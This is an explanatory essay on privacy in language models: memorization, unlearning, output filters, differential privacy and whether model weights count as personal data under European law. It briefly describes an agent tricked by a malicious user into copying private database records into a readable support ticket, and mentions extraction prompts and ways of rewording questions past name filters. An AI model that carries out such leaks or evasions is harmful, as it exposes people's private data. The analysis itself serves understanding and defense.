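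| Kind of incident | Share of papers | Possible without being in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| A model reproduces its training data | 48.4% | No |
| Chats leak from the company or through its policies | 43.6% | Yes |
| An AI agent leaks chats or documents it is using | 2.0% | Yes |
| A model infers private facts from harmless details | 5.8% | Yes |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% | Yes |

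Chats can leak even if the company never trains on them. In January 2025, security researchers found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database unprotected that contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok became publicly searchable because users pressed a share button without realizing what it would do. If Hanne's chat had been among them, readers would also have learned about her manager, who never used the chatbot.

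An agent can leak information because it can read private files and send messages. In one case, a malicious user tricked an agent connected to a company's database into copying private data into a support ticket that the user could read. Such a database may hold data about customers who have never heard of the agent.

A model can infer personal attributes from just a text or a picture. Staufer, Staab and colleagues (2023) found that large models could infer traits such as location, gender or income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. In April 2025, people began uploading photos of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often correctly named the place. Suppose Hanne's neighbor has never posted anything online, but someone pastes into a chatbot a message in which he complains about the last ferry, the price of diesel and his sore knees. A model could infer roughly where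 he lives, how old he is and perhaps what he does for a living.

The agents that unmask pseudonymous accounts gather scattered facts from the live web. Mireshghallah and Li give another example, in which ChatGPT found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. A pet's name can be sensitive because websites often ask for it when someone has forgotten their password.

Holmen's case doesn't fit any of the five kinds well, because each involves either true information reaching the wrong person or a good guess, and the murder story was neither true nor a good guess.

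A language model sorted the papers, but the counts are probably accurate, since its labels matched a human reader's on 96% of a sample of 50. But the number of papers on a problem doesn't measure how much harm the problem causes, and Mireshghallah and Li support their claim about harm with examples, not rates. Their first category also includes work on differential privacy and unlearning, which address a record's influence on a model as well as leaks. Their claim that models rarely reproduce pre-training text that appeared only a few times is better supported, since the Hubble results agree with it. They do consider memorization during fine-tuning a real danger.

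If they are right about where the harm lies, being in the training data is a poor guide to who needs protection from exposure. Even if no model ever reproduces Hanne's post, a chatbot could still work out her illness from a letter a colleague pastes into it. Her neighbor faces the same risk, and removing either of them from the training data would not prevent it.

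## Trials of removing a person from a trained model

Suppose Hanne learns that a company trained a model on her forum post, and she asks the company to remove her from it. The company could retrain the model without the post, adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if the post had never been in the data, or leave the model alone and block what it writes about her. It could also have used differential privacy during the original training, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, and several of them reduce how much the model reveals about a person without removing the influence of that person's data on its behavior.

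### Retraining without the data

The most thorough method, which Staufer calls exact unlearning, is to delete the person's records and run the whole training again. The deleted records then have no influence on the new model, which ends any exposure that came from them. The new model can still guess Hanne's illness from a letter or invent a crime for her, as it could for someone who was never in the data.

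Retraining a model is expensive. The Decoder reports that training Apertus, an open Swiss language model, took up to 4,096 graphics chips and 15 trillion tokens. No company would repeat that to remove one person's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers may collect deletion requests and process them in batches. The old model would stay in use until the next batch, and anyone who had downloaded its weights could keep them.

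A new version of a model isn't always retrained from scratch. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the developers removed personal data before training and honored websites' opt-outs, even retroactively. But according to *Apertus v1.5 8B*, version 1.5 was made by training version 1.0 further. If someone had asked for deletion between the two versions, leaving their data out of the new training material would not have undone what version 1.0 learned from it.

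The developer also needs to know what to delete. A search engine can remove a link that someone sends it, but a model has no entry for Hanne for the company to look up. Staufer points out that existing deletion methods assume somebody has already listed the data to remove. For Hanne, a complete list would include her replies, the copy of her post on another site and the newspaper caption.

### When one person's deletion exposes another

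Borkar and colleagues found that even completely deleting one person's data can harm someone else. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on the result. They prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and noted every training address that appeared in its output. Then they removed those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model on what remained, and repeated the prompts. The new model did not output the removed addresses, but it revealed others that the first one had not. They kept removing and retraining, and by the fourth round the prompts produced no new addresses.

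Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs as the cause, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than these five did.

The newly exposed addresses were already almost as predictable to the first model as the ones it revealed, which probably explains why they appeared. Suppose that after the words "contact Hanne M", a model gives Hanne Myrvik's address a probability of 40% and Hanne Moen's 35%, with the remaining 25% spread over other text. A program that always picks the most probable text will produce Myrvik's address every time. If the developer deletes Myrvik's address and retrains, and the other probabilities keep their proportions, Moen's rises to 35/60, or 58%. The program now produces Moen's address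 every time, though nobody changed her data or asked her about the deletion.

Adding people's data can expose others too. When Borkar and colleagues let the models choose at random among probable words, a model fine-tuned on the full set of addresses output up to about 7.5 times as many addresses from one tenth of the set as a model fine-tuned on that tenth alone. Large deletions may therefore protect some of the people who remain, and it is hard to predict who will gain or lose from any one request. The experiments used small models and covered only email addresses, many of which share first names. A post like Hanne's, which appears twice among billions of pre-training documents, is probably much harder to extract. But a developer that retrains after a deletion has good reason to test the new model for leaks about everyone, not just the person who asked.

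### How unlearning works

Unlearning tries to get the result of retraining without the cost, by adjusting the weights of the finished model. One common method runs part of the training backwards:

1. The developer assembles a forget set, here Hanne's post, and a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well.
2. The software gives the model part of the post, "the neurologist says I can't drive for a ...", and computes the probability of the actual next word, "year".
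3. During training, the software adjusted the weights to raise that probability. Now it adjusts them to lower it.
4. The software trains the model on some of the retain set in the usual way, to limit the damage to everything else.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model predicts the post no better than similar text it has never seen.

Mathematically, the software tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

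surprise at the retain set − λ · surprise at the forget set

The surprise at a word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives it, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of forgetting relative to keeping. Suppose a model that had never seen the post would give "year" a probability of 10%. Its surprise would be 2.3, and unlearning should stop when the trained model's surprise reaches that value. But the formula keeps rewarding higher surprise, even if the probability drops to one in a million and the surprise rises to 13.8. A model that had never seen the post wouldn't treat such an ordinary word as almost impossible.

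Ha and colleagues show that a formula with a forgetting term like this has no lower limit, so the adjustments can go on until they damage the whole model. They saw this damage when they tested the removal of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. Running training backwards stopped Llama 3.2 from revealing the chosen details, but its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 71% to 32%. After they applied a related method to Gemma 3, it answered with strings of repeated months and numbers. These tests used no retain set, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that a good one can reduce the damage.

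### Unlearning the Hubble biographies

Wei and colleagues also used their planted biographies to test unlearning. They took the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, selected the biographies that had appeared 256 times, and designated half to be forgotten and half to be kept. A perfect method would make the model do as badly on the first half as a model that had never seen those biographies, and change nothing else.

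The trials covered three methods, each with many settings. Two disrupt the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text, and the third, SatImp, varies how strongly each word counts in the unlearning. None reached the target. All three made the model forget the chosen biographies to some degree, but also made it worse at the biographies it was supposed to keep. The same happened with passages from books. SatImp came closest to the target. Using the biographies to be kept as the retain set, instead of general encyclopedia text, did not change the overall pattern, and the other two methods did worse.

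The biographies follow one template, so the methods had to separate people whose records differ only in the details. Real records may be easier to tell apart, but members of an epilepsy forum also write about the same kinds of seizures, medicines and driving bans. Unlearning one member's posts could make the model worse at recalling another's, or at giving advice about epilepsy. The test was also unusual because 256 copies leave a strong trace. Hanne's post probably left a very weak one, so an unlearning method would have less to remove, and it would be harder to tell whether the method had worked.

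Unlearned content can also return. Ha and colleagues cite studies in which it returned after a little further training on related text, or after the weights were stored at lower precision. They attribute this to unlearning methods that suppress the visible signs of the data without removing its effect on the weights.

Memorized details can reappear even when nobody has tried to unlearn them. Borkar and colleagues found that models stopped revealing some addresses during training, then revealed them again after training on text that shared parts of those addresses. They also studied 177 addresses that models revealed only some time after training on them. When they removed later text containing matching names and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 stayed hidden. A company that unlearned Hanne's post and then kept training on new Norwegian forum posts could therefore undo the unlearning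 without noticing.

### Checking that a deletion worked

Hanne can't check any of this from outside. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that a person who requests deletion is entitled to evidence that the developer carried it out. The developer has both the old and new models, so it can measure how much the update changed the model's predictions of Hanne's text and compare that with the change for text it kept. A clear difference is evidence that the update targeted her data. An outsider with only the new model should not see a clear difference between its predictions of her text and of ordinary text, because that difference could reveal whose data the developer had deleted.

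A gap doesn't prove that the model now behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) proposes testing that directly by comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the records. The audit also measures how much predictions shift after routine updates, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary change for a deletion. The developer needs to retrain only to validate the audit, not for every request. But the method covers fine-tuning data, so while it might work for the letter Hanne approved with a thumbs-up, validating it for her forum post would mean repeating pre-training.

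### Blocking a person's name

A company can also stop its product from showing certain information. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people covered by some privacy laws can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses, for example when it is inaccurate, excessive or no longer appropriate. The company reviews each request.

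One way to honor a removal request is to add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's text before the user sees it. The filter changes what users see but not the model's weights, so the person's data still influences the model's answers.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer, Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood. The programmer Willison (2024) pointed out that the same names caused no problem for developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the block was in the consumer app. Several of the people named had complained about false statements by ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court.

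The block was crude. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that ChatGPT ended any conversation in which a user typed one of the blocked names, and that even asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left caused an error. Many people are named David Mayer, and nobody could tell which of them the block was for. The block also drew attention to the name, which people discussed in several threads on a conspiracy forum. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The Independent reported that the name later worked again while others stayed blocked.

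Blocking the name "Hanne Myrvik" would stop ChatGPT from telling a stranger who typed it that she had lost her licence after a crash. It would also cut off conversations about anyone else with that name. The block might miss a question about "busmor", or about the woman who drives the school bus in her town. Better filters could judge the meaning of an answer, but someone might still get around them by rewording the question.

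When anyone can download a model, a filter works only if whoever runs the model applies it. The information page *Apertus 70B 2509* describes a planned filter that would reflect the deletion requests the model's developers receive. Users would have to download the filter themselves, and according to the page, none is available yet.

### Overwriting a fact with a false one

Ha and colleagues' tool, Whiteout, also tries to stop a model from revealing a fact, but by changing the weights. Someone who finds that a model gives out their birthday, email address or home address asks the developer to stop it. An outside body confirms who they are and that the detail is genuine. The developer then chooses a false replacement, such as an address that doesn't exist, has the model write about ten sentences that state it in different ways, and fine-tunes the model on them. The false detail becomes so much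 more probable that the true one is no more likely to appear than a wrong answer the model wasn't trained to give.

Ha and colleagues tested this on six open models and on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. They used details that the models already revealed about public figures, and planted other details in some of the open models. Before the change, the open models gave the true details in most of their answers. Afterwards they never did, even when the researchers described the person without naming them or repeatedly asked for a different answer. The result held for up to 500 requests at once on the three models tested at that scale. Llama 3.2's score for physical reasoning fell from 71% to 68%, and the other scores also changed little. On GPT-4o-mini, each request cost about $0.14.

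The researchers also tried to recover the true details. In one test, they assumed that an attacker knew the details of four of the five people protected in a model, and trained the model on those four until it gave them correctly again. This did not recover the fifth person's detail, and neither did storing the weights with less precision. Other researchers have yet to attack the method, and outside attackers sometimes break defenses that the inventors could not.

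The evidence for commercial models is more limited. OpenAI's safeguards already prevented GPT-4o-mini from giving out home addresses, so Ha and colleagues could test only six items: four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings.

Unlike a filter, Whiteout makes the model state something false about a real person. In more than 80% of answers, the models repeated the invented detail exactly. A made-up street may be a good way to protect a judge. Hanne's epilepsy is outside the three kinds of detail tested, and to hide it the developer would have to invent a different diagnosis or say that she was healthy. Either statement could mislead an employer or a doctor. Whiteout would also be an odd remedy for Holmen, who complained that ChatGPT said false things about him. The technique can also spread misinformation. Five invented sentences were enough to make two open models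 give a Salt Lake City address for the White House.

Whiteout also leaves most of a person's influence in place. If Hanne's post made the model better at drafting letters about illness, the model would keep that improvement after the developer replaced her birthday.

### Training with differential privacy from the start

The methods described so far depend on someone making a request, but training with differential privacy protects even people who never learn that they are in the data, such as Hanne's brother. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was, at its release, the largest open model trained this way from the beginning. It has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as one of its ordinary Gemma 2 models.

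The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or even a whole document. The software drew most documents fewer than three times but some as many as seven, and each copy counts separately. If it drew Hanne's post seven times, the limit for the whole post would rise to an ε of 14, which is too high to guarantee much. The copy on the other site would weaken the guarantee further.

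In practice, the model seems to reveal much less than the guarantee permits. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorization, even counting near-copies, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared showed some. They tested only for long copied passages, so the model could still have retained a short fact about someone.

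Private training makes the model considerably less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Reasoning about social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
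| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement says that the added noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches of examples and more computation. Ha and colleagues think developers of mainstream models are unlikely to adopt the method.

The large loss on trivia fits the theory, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences has little effect on a model trained this way. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that such models tend to make false statements about rare subjects rather than say less about them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, some of them about recent AI products, and had it write articles on the same subjects. Without private training,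 the original articles supported an average of 37.7% of its claims about the AI subjects. With an ε of 8, the figure was 31.6%, about the same as for a GPT-J that had never seen the articles. VaultGemma also made more false statements than ordinary Gemma models. If the same happens when users ask about people, private training would reveal fewer true facts about someone like Holmen and might produce more invented ones.

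Differentially private training has an advantage for third parties because it limits how much removing one sequence can change the probability of any outcome, including the model revealing someone else's address. With an ε of 2, and ignoring δ, the removal can make that disclosure at most e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely. Ordinary retraining puts no such limit on the effect that Borkar and colleagues found.

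*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, deals with private fine-tuning. This takes less compute than private pretraining, but the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. It would protect Hanne's letter to her manager but leave her forum post as exposed as before. The VaultGemma team had already warned that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

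### Which links each method ends

The table applies to one person's records. Removing those records would hardly change how a model ranks job applicants with epilepsy, whichever method the developer used.

| Method | Does it end exposure? | Does it end influence? | Possible effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | Yes, for facts that came only from the deleted records | Yes, if the developer finds every copy | May expose someone else's details |
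| Unlearning | Not reliably; the content may return | Not reliably | Can damage what the model learned from similar people's records |
| Blocking outputs | Only in products that use the filter, and only for questions it catches | No | Can block people with the same name |
| Overwriting with Whiteout | Yes in tests, for birthdays, email addresses and home addresses | No | None found in tests, but others can misuse the technique |
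| Training with differential privacy | Largely, for text that appears in few sequences | No, but it limits it | Limits how far one deletion can expose others |

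## Whether a trained model counts as personal data

If Hanne asks a company to delete her data, European law covers the copy of her forum post in the company's training files. It also covers the trained model if the weights contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the weights contain such information, storing, selling and running the model all count as processing it. Anyone who decides why and how to do these things is a controller, who needs a legal basis and has to respond to people like Hanne. If the weights contain no such information, the duties largely cover only the training set, what users type into the model and what it writes back.

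The answer also affects what happens to a model whose developer broke the law in training it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes three cases. If the model still contains personal data and the developer keeps using it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use. If another company deploys a model that contains personal data, it should first check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the original breach shouldn't affect that use. A developer that trained a model unlawfully therefore has a strong reason to claim that the model is anonymous.

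### The European test

The view that some models are themselves personal data goes back to Veale, Binns and Edwards's *Algorithms that Remember* (2018). They pointed to membership inference and to model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs details of the training data from the model. They argued that a model open to such attacks resembles pseudonymized data, because someone with the right extra information can connect it to real people.

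The EDPB took up the question after the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It answered that some models never are, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody intended it. The EDPB accepts that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each of these events is insignificant:

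1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Both conditions have to hold for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any other information that could help. They must also consider people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

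The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. They should also check the ratio of training data to weights, and who tested the model, when and how. The tests could cover membership inference, the reproduction of training text and the reconstruction of records. The EDPB treats no single item as conclusive, and it warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

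### The test applied to an invented model

A Norwegian company builds a model called Fjell to help patients with paperwork. Its training data includes 4 million posts from patient forums, with names masked. The company then fine-tunes Fjell on 2,000 letters that users approved, including Hanne's, and leaves the names in. People can download the weights or use Fjell through a chat window, where a filter blocks medical details about named individuals.

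The company gives the regulator the results of two tests. In the first, it prompted Fjell with the opening words of 10,000 randomly chosen forum posts, and the model reproduced none of them. In the second, it turned the filter off and asked about each letter writer by name. Fjell gave the right diagnosis for two of them, and a comparison model that hadn't trained on the letters did not.

Although just two of the 2,000 people are affected, a stranger needs only their names to learn their diagnoses. The filter might satisfy the second condition for people who use the chat window, but it doesn't help satisfy the first, because people can also download the weights. A regulator would probably conclude that Fjell is not anonymous.

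The company can fairly cheaply return to the version of the model from before fine-tuning and repeat that stage without the letters. It would also have to withdraw the published weights, though it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

Memorization of the forum posts is harder to rule out. The test found none in a random sample of 10,000 posts, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 1,200 of the 4 million posts. The test also covered only verbatim memorization. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so regulators could reasonably disagree about whether this testing is enough. They might accept less if only the company's employees could use Fjell, since the EDPB says the range of likely attacks is different for an internal model.

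### Hamburg's case against

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority reached the opposite conclusion in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (Hamburg DPA, 2024). The paper argued that no language model stores personal data, whatever the developer trained it on.

Its main argument is based on how a model represents text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens is about anyone, and they all appear in many other words. The weights reflect how tokens relate to each other. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). This pattern in the German language gives no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

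The authority then compares this with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each points to a particular person or to something connected with them. The authority says tokens and weights lack this targeted association, so it doesn't matter how good anyone's means of identifying people are. It also cites the Danish regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report. A report that contains only totals and conclusions isn't personal data, even if it was based on personal data.

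The argument about tokens would also imply that text files can't be personal data. A text file stores "Mia Müller" as separate characters, none of which is about her, yet a file that says she lied is clearly personal data. The classification depends on whether the arrangement of the pieces lets someone recover information about her. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even in an encoded form that only a machine can read. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that models do store certain facts, including personal ones. Ahmed and colleagues also recovered near-complete novels, which are far more than general patterns of language.

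The comparison with a statistical report works for most of what a model learns, but even totals can reveal one person's details. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that the five engineers on one team earn €480,000 in total, so anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

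Hamburg's second argument is that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort. Under EU case law, means of identification don't count if they are illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labor. The authority says that models usually reproduce training data only under targeted attacks, which take expertise and may be illegal in Germany. An attacker also needs the original training data to tell a real record from an invented one. The authority knew of an attack that cost only $200 in queries, but objected that this figure didn't include the researchers' skill or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

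Some of this is out of date. GPT-J generated real Enron addresses when given a blank email header, a prompt that takes no expertise to write, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier still. But Hamburg is right that a stranger often can't tell a true answer from a false one. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of a whole workforce, but gets only one right and can't tell which. It doesn't count this as identification, because the result isn't reliable enough to be a basis for treating anyone differently. If Fjell generated a statement that Hanne had epilepsy, a stranger might have no reason to believe it, but a colleague who knew she had stopped driving probably would.

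Others place the personal data partly outside the model. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a Swiss law firm's analysis, treats the prompt as the means of identification, so the answer depends on whether people are reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application. Jensen, in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, separates data from information. For example, the number 3 is not information about Jensen until someone adds that it is how many children Jensen has. Jensen suggests that weights are technically not personal data but contain personal information. The distinction may make little difference under the GDPR, which defines personal data as a kind of information.

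Hamburg's data protection authority says that training must still comply with the GDPR, and that people can ask for access, correction or deletion where a chatbot's input or output concerns them. But it considers a model stored on a company's server irrelevant to data protection law, and says that a breach in training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

The extraction evidence favors the EDPB's case-by-case approach over a rule that no model contains personal data. Regulators throughout the EU are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, whereas Hamburg presented its paper as a contribution to the debate. Even in Germany, the federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. But finding some personal data in a model may not help Hanne much. If Fjell fails the test because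 of two other people's letters, the GDPR applies to the model, but her right to deletion still covers only data about her. She would have to show, or the company would have to find, that the weights contain data about her.

### When the answer depends on who holds the data

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (CJEU, 2025), usually called EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names. Five complaints said the Board hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The Board replied that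 the comments it sent weren't personal data.

The CJEU held that pseudonymized data need not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person". If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, the comment could be anonymous for Deloitte but still personal data for the Board. The Board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

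The case wasn't about AI, but the reasoning could apply to weights. A developer that still has its training files can compare the model's output with them to see whom the output concerns. A company that only uses the model to summarize invoices may have no realistic way to learn about anyone in the training data. The same weights could then be personal data for the developer and anonymous for that company.

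Publishing the weights makes that argument much harder. In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB says that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data on to someone who may be able to identify people, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. It adds that anyone may be able to access publicly available data. A controller may have to consider people such as colleagues, neighbors, investigative journalists and criminals. The EDPB gives no example involving open weights, but its rules suggest that a developer who publishes a model has to assess it against the most capable people likely to download it. For Hanne, that might be a neighbor with a laptop who already knows about the bus, the ferry and her brother. A contract that forbids users to look for personal data would not be enough, because the EDPB treats contractual limits only as a supplement to technical protection.

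These guidelines are the newest on anonymization, but they are still a draft, with public consultation ending October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The law they interpret may also change. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) reports continuing attempts to revive a withdrawn proposal for a new definition of personal data.

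The draft also contains a test that closely resembles the researchers' definition of influence. The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference about someone comes from their own data by producing the supposedly anonymous data twice, with and without that person's records. If the inference works only with the records, the data relates to that person. For a model, this would mean comparing versions trained with and without Hanne's post. A diagnosis that only the first version gives would be evidence that the model isn't anonymous, but an email address that both versions guess from her name and employer wouldn't be.

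The same test leaves out group effects. The EDPB describes a bank whose anonymized loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. If the bank uses this pattern to make a prediction about a new applicant who isn't in the records, the prediction is personal data about the applicant. The old records don't become personal data, because the prediction rests on a general pattern. A model that ranks applicants with epilepsy lower could likewise be anonymous under this test, although the bus company would still be processing Hanne's data when it ranked her application. A slight improvement in the model's letters wouldn't make the model personal data either, since it reveals nothing about her. The test therefore covers exposure, but not most influence or any purely group effects.

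### Copies of songs, photographs and articles

Courts have examined the contents of a model's weights more directly in copyright cases, where the question is whether the model is a copy of the works it trained on. In November 2025, two courts gave different answers within a week. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German collecting society for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the memorized lyrics were present in the weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London dismissed a claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, reasoning that its weights didn't store or reproduce the works.

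The two cases differed in their facts as well as their law. The Munich court had matching lyrics as evidence, while Getty's claim was about whether a model that had learned from photographs without storing them could still be an infringing copy. Getty had also dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. The Munich decision was open to appeal, and the London judge later allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

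*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher says that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot reproduced them. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) gave a non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026. He recommends that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training isn't an online use of a press publication. He discusses those questions anyway and concludes that training involves reproducing works, but he calls some of his views on them provisional. The Court hasn't ruled yet, and if it follows his recommendation, its judgment won't decide whether weights contain copies.

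In the United States, more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts applying current law will likely find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases and had no clients as of July 2026.) Their predicted rule resembles the EDPB's test, since both depend on what people can realistically get out of the model.

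The copyright rulings don't settle the privacy question. In discussing Szpunar's opinion, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that copyright protects an author's expression but not facts. A model that answers "Hanne Myrvik has epilepsy" reveals the kind of information that privacy law protects, even though it copies no protected sentence from her post. Conversely, a model that recites a song may contain a copy of it without containing personal data about the people in its training set. The rights can also belong to different people. If the model reproduced the newspaper photograph, the photographer might have a copyright claim, while Hanne would have a privacy claim. The Munich judgment does weaken Hamburg's general argument that weights hold only abstract patterns, because the court found specific texts in them.

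### California's definition

California's Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This wording avoids Hamburg's argument about tokens, because it depends on what a system can output, not on how the weights represent it. The law leaves open how likely the output has to be, and whether a system still counts if a filter reliably blocks that output.

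The amendment may do less for people like Hanne than it first appears. California's law excludes much of the information that people have lawfully made available to the general public. If she lived there, her post on an open forum could fall outside the definition regardless of what the model had retained. Her chat about the desk job was never public, so it would have a much better chance of protection.

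## Duties owed to training-data subjects, and how they work in practice

Under the GDPR, a developer that scrapes Hanne's forum post has to tell her what it is doing, consider her objections, show her the data, correct mistakes and sometimes delete her records. These duties apply to its training files, and to the model if the model isn't anonymous. Most of them work only if Hanne knows the developer has her post and the developer can find it, and scraping makes both unlikely.

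### Being told

The company had to tell Hanne how it would use her letter when she typed it into the chatbot. A developer that gets personal data from somewhere else has at most a month to inform the people concerned, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026). It has to tell them who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal ground, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data, and what rights they have. It usually also has to say where it got the data.

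The scraper has no address for "busmor". The GDPR exempts a developer from informing people individually if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The developer must weigh that effort against the intrusion on people's privacy, write down its reasoning, and publish a general notice instead. CNIL says a company that still has its customers' email addresses should always use them to inform those customers. If posts identify their writers only indirectly, as Hanne's post does, a general notice will usually be enough, because the developer would have to collect more information to identify them.

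The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping illustrate the exception with two cases, which PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) describes. In the first, a developer collects twenty years of social media and forum posts, without direct identifiers, and doesn't have to contact the writers. In the second, the developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses attached, and has to contact each of them. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the exception is essentially reserved for archiving, research and statistics, which is hard to reconcile with the first case. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), from another firm, says AI developers can use the exception if they can justify it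 case by case.

Removing names therefore also weakens the duty to inform. If the scraper had kept Hanne's name and email address, it might have had to write to her. Once it discards her handle, it has a good reason not to contact her, although many people in her town could still recognize her from the post.

The regulators also differ on how much the general notice should reveal. When a developer uses many websites, CNIL generally accepts a list of categories, such as discussion forums about health. The EDPB wants a list of sources "to the greatest extent possible", as Sidley reports, and regards a searchable list of the scraped pages as good practice. Hanne could look up her forum in a searchable list, but she would learn very little from the category "health forums". The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content,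 but CNIL says the summary provides only some of the information the GDPR requires.

Privacy World objects that a website notice is "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". Hanne would have to suspect a particular company and look for its notice, and her brother doesn't even know about the post. CNIL says people should also be told if a model has memorized their personal data, and it recommends that developers explain the risk of the model repeating the data and offer a way to report it. For particularly sensitive data, CNIL advises developers to wait a reasonable time between informing people and starting to train, since their rights are much harder to apply afterwards. The wait would help people who receive a letter, but hardly anyone would notice a web page in time.

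### Legitimate interest, the ground that replaces consent

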